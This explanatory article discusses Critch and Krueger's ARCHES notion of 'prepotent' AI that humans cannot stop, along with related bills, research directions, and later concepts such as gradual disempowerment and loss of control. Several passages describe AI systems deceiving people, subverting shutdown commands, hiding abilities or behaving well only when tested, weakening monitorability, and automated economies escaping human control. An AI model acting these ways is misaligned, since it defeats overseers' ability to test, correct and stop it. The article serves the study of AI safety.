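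These figures are useful because regulators can apply them before anyone knows what a model can do. But a model above the threshold might be easy to switch off, and a simple self-copying system trained with far less computation might be impossible to stop. S. 2938 also covers incidents in which people lose control of AI. These are closer to prepotence, but they reveal the danger only after something has gone wrong.

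The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is based on abilities instead. It has not become law. A summary from Sanders' Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

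The part about disempowering humanity is the closest of these provisions to prepotence, but it might also cover an AI system that undermines one government and that the rest of the world could still stop. The definition also requires the system to be able to plan, which would exclude a replicator that overwhelmed people mindlessly, like a virus.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, or to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify one's own functions.

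This test is much looser than the one Critch and Krueger want researchers to develop, because a trait that could lead to superintelligence may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that its sponsors say today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description it would outlaw existing systems. Supporters could reply that a ban has to apply early to work before people lose control. Even so, researchers cannot use a list that already covers existing systems to tell how close any of them is to being unstoppable.

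The sponsors are also concerned about whether people can turn AI off. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous abilities the bill targets. A system with this ability would be harder to stop but not necessarily prepotent, because it might still stop when someone cut the power.

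None of these provisions measures whether people could stop a system. To measure that, regulators would have to compare what the system could do with everything people could do together to stop it, and nobody yet has a theory for making that comparison.

### Human belief inference

Direction 7 is an example of how research meant to make AI safer could also help make it prepotent. It is research on building AI systems that can work out what people believe about the world. Critch and Krueger give the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. An intern who assumes that the doctor knows about the allergy might conclude that she wants to harm the patient, or that the allergy has gone. A more sensible intern would realize that the doctor may not know about the allergy, and ask.

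An AI system that learns what people want by watching them faces the same problem. Critch and Krueger write it as B(p) = b, where p is a person's preferences, b is the person's behavior, and B is the process that turns preferences into behavior. The system observes b and tries to infer p. But B depends partly on what the person believes, so a system that is wrong about the doctor's beliefs will also be wrong about her preferences. If people fail at something because they are misinformed, the system may conclude that they wanted to fail.

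The same ability could help an AI system deceive people, since knowing what someone believes makes it easier to work out how to change their mind. A system that could deceive all of society might become prepotent through persuasion. One that was already prepotent for other reasons might only need to deceive its creators into deploying it too early.

Critch and Krueger also warned that a system able to infer beliefs from text might absorb all the knowledge on the internet in a form it could use. This would remove one of the main barriers to prepotence, which is that a powerful machine cannot automatically use the knowledge humanity has built up over generations.

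Language models have since removed much of this barrier, at least for written knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. It found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Language models gained most of this knowledge by learning to predict text, without the explicit models of human beliefs that Critch and Krueger discuss under Direction 7, so holding back research on belief inference probably would not have preserved the barrier. Some knowledge, such as many of the skills of chip factory workers, remains out of reach because nobody has written it down. Absorbing what people have written has not made AI prepotent, so other barriers must also matter.

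### Recognizing prepotence before deployment

Several directions could help developers notice that a system is prepotent before they release it. Under Direction 1, researchers would develop ways to inspect how a system works and explain its decisions. Critch and Krueger stress that explanations should inform people, not merely convince them. Rewarding a system for convincing explanations may train it to deceive people whenever it makes a mistake.

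Direction 2 aims to get AI systems to report how confident they are. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the statements it assigns a 90% probability are true. Developers could ask such a system how likely it is that another system is prepotent. But there is no record of past prepotent systems to check the answer against, and good calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to this one.

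Testing is difficult for a different reason. Critch and Krueger warned that a system might hide its abilities, which is easier if it can tell when someone is testing it. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but testers can no longer assume that it does. A good result is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Monitoring the model after release may not make up for this. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* signs from its pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

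Critch and Krueger saw that a system's awareness of tests could have both good and bad effects. Under Direction 20, developers would build systems that consider whether they are running in a test, in real use or on a hacker's computer. A system that thought it might be in a test could be more willing to shut down on command, because its developers might never deploy it if it refused. This works only while the system is unsure, because a system that can reliably tell tests from real use can obey in the test and behave differently afterward.

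### Human-compatible equilibria

Even if no individual system hides anything, competition could still push people out of the economy and leave them unable to influence it. Direction 29 is a search for economic and social roles in which nobody would have much reason to replace a person with an AI system. Critch and Krueger give the example of a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in search rankings, so she lets such a firm choose her layout, then choose her headlines, and finally write the whole blog. An AI system could replace a person in the same way if it were faster, made better decisions, or were easier to trust because others could inspect how it works.

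To study this mathematically, Critch and Krueger use program equilibrium. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace her own. This differs from the more familiar Nash equilibrium, in which neither player has a reason to change strategy, because the players are considering whether to replace the decision-maker itself.

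Program equilibrium applies to programs, not people, so ARCHES uses a program P to model a human H who interacts with an AI system Q. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in a program equilibrium and P's play against Q accurately predicts how H would play against Q. Any assurance this gives depends on how good the model is. If P leaves out a weakness that H has, someone may still have a reason to replace H.

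There is some reason to think such equilibria could involve cooperation. Critch has proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The programs cooperate by finding proofs about what the other will do. People cannot show their code, which makes it hard to prove that they are trustworthy, so a machine economy might exclude them. A good enough model of human behavior might help them prove it. But Critch and Krueger warn that the same mathematics could help people build groups of AI systems that cooperate very stably and leave humans out.

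## Reception and later use of the concept

Critch thinks AI is most likely to cause human extinction through competition among many systems and their owners. He explained why in 2020 on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast. His main concern was externalities, which are costs that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Drivers pollute the air because each gets the full benefit of a trip but bears only a tiny share of the damage. Similarly, companies might deploy AI systems that each do what their owners want but together make the Earth unlivable.

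### Early readers

An October 2020 essay, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, praises ARCHES for distinguishing existential safety from safety, delegation from alignment, and prepotent AI from superintelligent AI. The essayist had never questioned the assumption that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe until hearing Critch discuss externalities on the podcast.

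Critch gave a practical reason for the term "existential safety." Around 2015, people who worried about extinction began calling their subject "AI safety" because it was hard to discuss extinction openly. By 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was not really AI safety, a claim that makes little sense to anyone who works on preventing crashes. He also thought existential safety resembles ethics, because it requires many people and systems with different aims to avoid harming one another.

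The essay also raises the questions of whether the idea of a non-prepotent superintelligence makes sense and whether such a system could still threaten human existence. The definition in ARCHES allows for such a system, which could cause extinction if people never chose to switch it off.

Critch argued on the podcast that nobody should build prepotent AI, because humans are fragile. He included systems meant to protect humanity from other AI, since a mistake in one that people could not control would be fatal. Some readers rejected this advice. They argued that controllable AI may be more dangerous because it is easier to use as a weapon, and that people might be more careful with a system whose effects they obviously could not undo. They also argued that a worldwide ban on prepotent AI would itself have to be unstoppable.

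The point about weapons is serious, but the other two are weaker. Developers will be especially careful with a prepotent system only if they realize it is prepotent, and ARCHES warns that they may not. A ban enforced by humans would not be prepotent, because humans could agree to repeal it. A ban would come close to prepotence only if people handed enforcement to machines they could no longer override.

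### The extinction threshold

Other readers complained that ARCHES counts a prepotent system as misaligned only if humanity cannot survive it, which leaves out some very bad outcomes. Critch and Krueger had anticipated this objection and chose extinction as the criterion because people can agree on what it means and that it matters. On the podcast, Critch suggested "societal-scale risks" as a name for the wider group of dangers, so that people working on them would not have to argue over which were worse than extinction.

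Even extinction has unclear cases. The October 2020 essay describes one in which all humans replace themselves with digital copies of their minds, which may or may not count as extinction. Still, deciding what counts as extinction is a narrower problem than deciding which of all possible futures are unacceptable.

In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* defined AI existential safety as preventing risks from AI that are at least comparable to human extinction "in terms of their moral significance." He called this "a bit more general" than the definition in ARCHES and thought it fairly close to how Bostrom uses "existential risk." The new definition can cover permanent mass suffering, for example, but it brings back the moral debate that ARCHES was meant to avoid.

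### Would companies solve alignment anyway?

Critch expects companies to work hard on aligning one system with one user, because customers won't buy a powerful system that does not do what they want. He thinks companies have much less profit to make from ensuring that thousands of companies' systems are safe together. If such systems cause harm, it may also be unclear who was responsible for preventing it. On the podcast he therefore repeated the warning in ARCHES that progress on aligning single systems could make the danger arrive sooner, because it lets companies start selling those systems.

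Krueger disagreed with his co-author, Critch, and doubted that economic incentives would lead companies to solve even the simplest alignment problem well enough or soon enough. Some readers doubted Critch's other claim, that the combined effects of many systems are the greater danger. They argued that governments already have regulators and national security agencies, which would try to stop anything that might plausibly cause extinction. Humanity, they said, has also tended to handle such problems through laws and institutions, without much help from technical research. Krueger was less confident in those institutions and cited their failure on climate change.

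Critch and Krueger declined to rank their 29 directions, but six months later Critch gave ten existing research areas subjective scores for how much they help existential safety. He gave preference learning, Direction 6 in ARCHES, 1 out of 10. He expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. Interpretability, which makes the reasoning of AI systems easier to understand, got 8, as did research on holding people and institutions accountable for what their systems do. Computational social choice, which uses algorithms to help groups make decisions, got 7.

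These scores reflect a theory of how technical research affects politics. A company can more easily dismiss a public demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if they are one year away. Researchers who develop those methods early therefore make regulation more realistic. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need certification to make synthetic viruses and must let outsiders audit their safety procedures. In 2020, almost no public rules stopped a technology company from privately developing something just as dangerous.

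He also calculated how reliable AI would have to be if people used it very often. Suppose society performs some AI-related operation a million times, and each use has the same independent chance *p* of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that all of them avoid it is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For this to reach even 55%, *p* must be about 99.99994%. Like the conditions for human survival, this calculation assumes independence, but real failures often share a cause. Still, it shows why a system that seems safe in a thousand tests may not be safe enough for the whole world to use.

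### The debate with Paul Christiano

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged these scores in the comments on the post. He argued that powerful AI systems might competently pursue aims nobody wants, so helping developers control what their systems try to do would directly reduce the danger. He also argued that aligned systems could help people negotiate agreements, represent them in markets and democracies, and strengthen existing organizations. He agreed that improving institutions was extremely important but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

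Part of the disagreement was about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so research that raises reliability makes the release earlier but not safer. Christiano suggested that companies might also value speed, and release a system once the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a fixed level. Research that improves reliability would then lead them to release more reliable but slower systems. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor.

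Neither model is obviously right for every product. A company that makes aircraft software may wait for a fixed level of reliability, while one that makes a chatbot may accept more errors in exchange for new abilities. Critch's score for robustness research, also 1 out of 10, depends partly on the assumption that companies usually wait for a fixed level of reliability.

Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal and powerful AI system would not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wanted AI systems to serve their users and also fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair. He thought this was necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%. He attributed the largest share of the risk he estimated to causes other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

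Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that Critch seemed too ready to assume that demands for regulation are legitimate. For example, established companies can capture a regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors. Filan still thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help prevent extinction, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive. Critch defended the European Union's data protection law, saying it had at least started the process of governments deciding what companies' systems may do.

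### From prepotent systems to robust processes

When Critch discusses computational social choice in the November 2020 post, he writes about "individually-alignable transformative AI," meaning transformative AI that developers can align with individual users. He moved further from the vocabulary of ARCHES in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which never uses the word "prepotent" and mentions ARCHES only for its discussion of how unemployment caused by automation could lead to extinction.

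A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

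He applies this to a "production web," a more detailed version of the machine economy in ARCHES. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies supply people with cheap goods, but they become too fast and complicated for regulators to follow and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In another version, companies automate engineering before management, but the outcome is the same because competition still rewards faster production.

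Shutting down or aligning one company's AI would not help much if a competitor took its place, so Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving AI systems better aims. ARCHES had already treated a whole economy as a possible prepotent system, but the 2021 post better explains why such an economy would keep growing.

The post also shows how hard it can be to tell whether people can stop something. At the end of the production web story, the companies' facilities are so "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that people cannot shut them down. Under the ARCHES definition, strong defenses could make the economy prepotent, but people's dependence on it alone could not. In one version, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them, and the companies might lose if those people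 changed sides.

A faster version comes closer to prepotence through replication. Automated organizations build factories that make more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and leads to five more every day. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. In the story, they shut down when their resources run out, but people would still have very little time to respond.

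Critch and Krueger both continued to work on dangers that no single AI system or developer causes. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published TASRA, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. Like the list of deployment types in ARCHES, it classifies risks by who is responsible and whether they act deliberately, but it covers many harms short of extinction. Krueger co-wrote the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment," which argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and governments as AI slowly replaces them, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

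Gradual disempowerment and prepotence can occur together, but either can occur without the other. People might lose their influence while still being physically able to switch everything off, in which case the AI would not be prepotent. A fast self-copying system could be prepotent from the day of its release, without any gradual decline in human influence beforehand.

### Loss of control

The word "prepotent" never became common, and people now usually discuss the same worry in terms of superintelligence or loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if people activated a superintelligent AI before solving alignment, they could never regain control of it or change its goals, and the result would probably be incompatible with human life. This scenario resembles misaligned prepotent AI, but it applies only to superintelligence,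 a restriction that Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid.

The restriction still seems to leave something out. The same work quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who expects AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it has superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, AI could acquire one of the three capabilities that ARCHES associates with prepotence while still far from superintelligent.

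The International AI Safety Report, which experts write to inform governments, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This differs from prepotence in several ways:

- *Scale.* A model that copied itself across the internet and did little else could be out of control, but it would not be prepotent unless it also transformed the Earth.
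- *Type of AI.* A simple replicator could be prepotent, but it is not general-purpose AI.
- *Certainty.* People may have no clear way to regain control and still find one later. Prepotence requires that no group of people could stop or reverse the impact.
- *Timing.* Loss of control is something that happens, while a system can be prepotent before anyone releases it.

Loss of control is often the more practical concept for governments, because they can investigate a small incident without first deciding whether it could have transformed the Earth. Prepotence is more useful for asking whether to release a system at all, since by the time an incident occurs, it might be too late to stop the system.

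Krueger now campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI development through Evitable, a nonprofit he founded. According to the Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)*, Critch argues that what people will do with AGI is a more important question than when it will arrive, and that searching for the "best" values to give AI is a philosophical trap.
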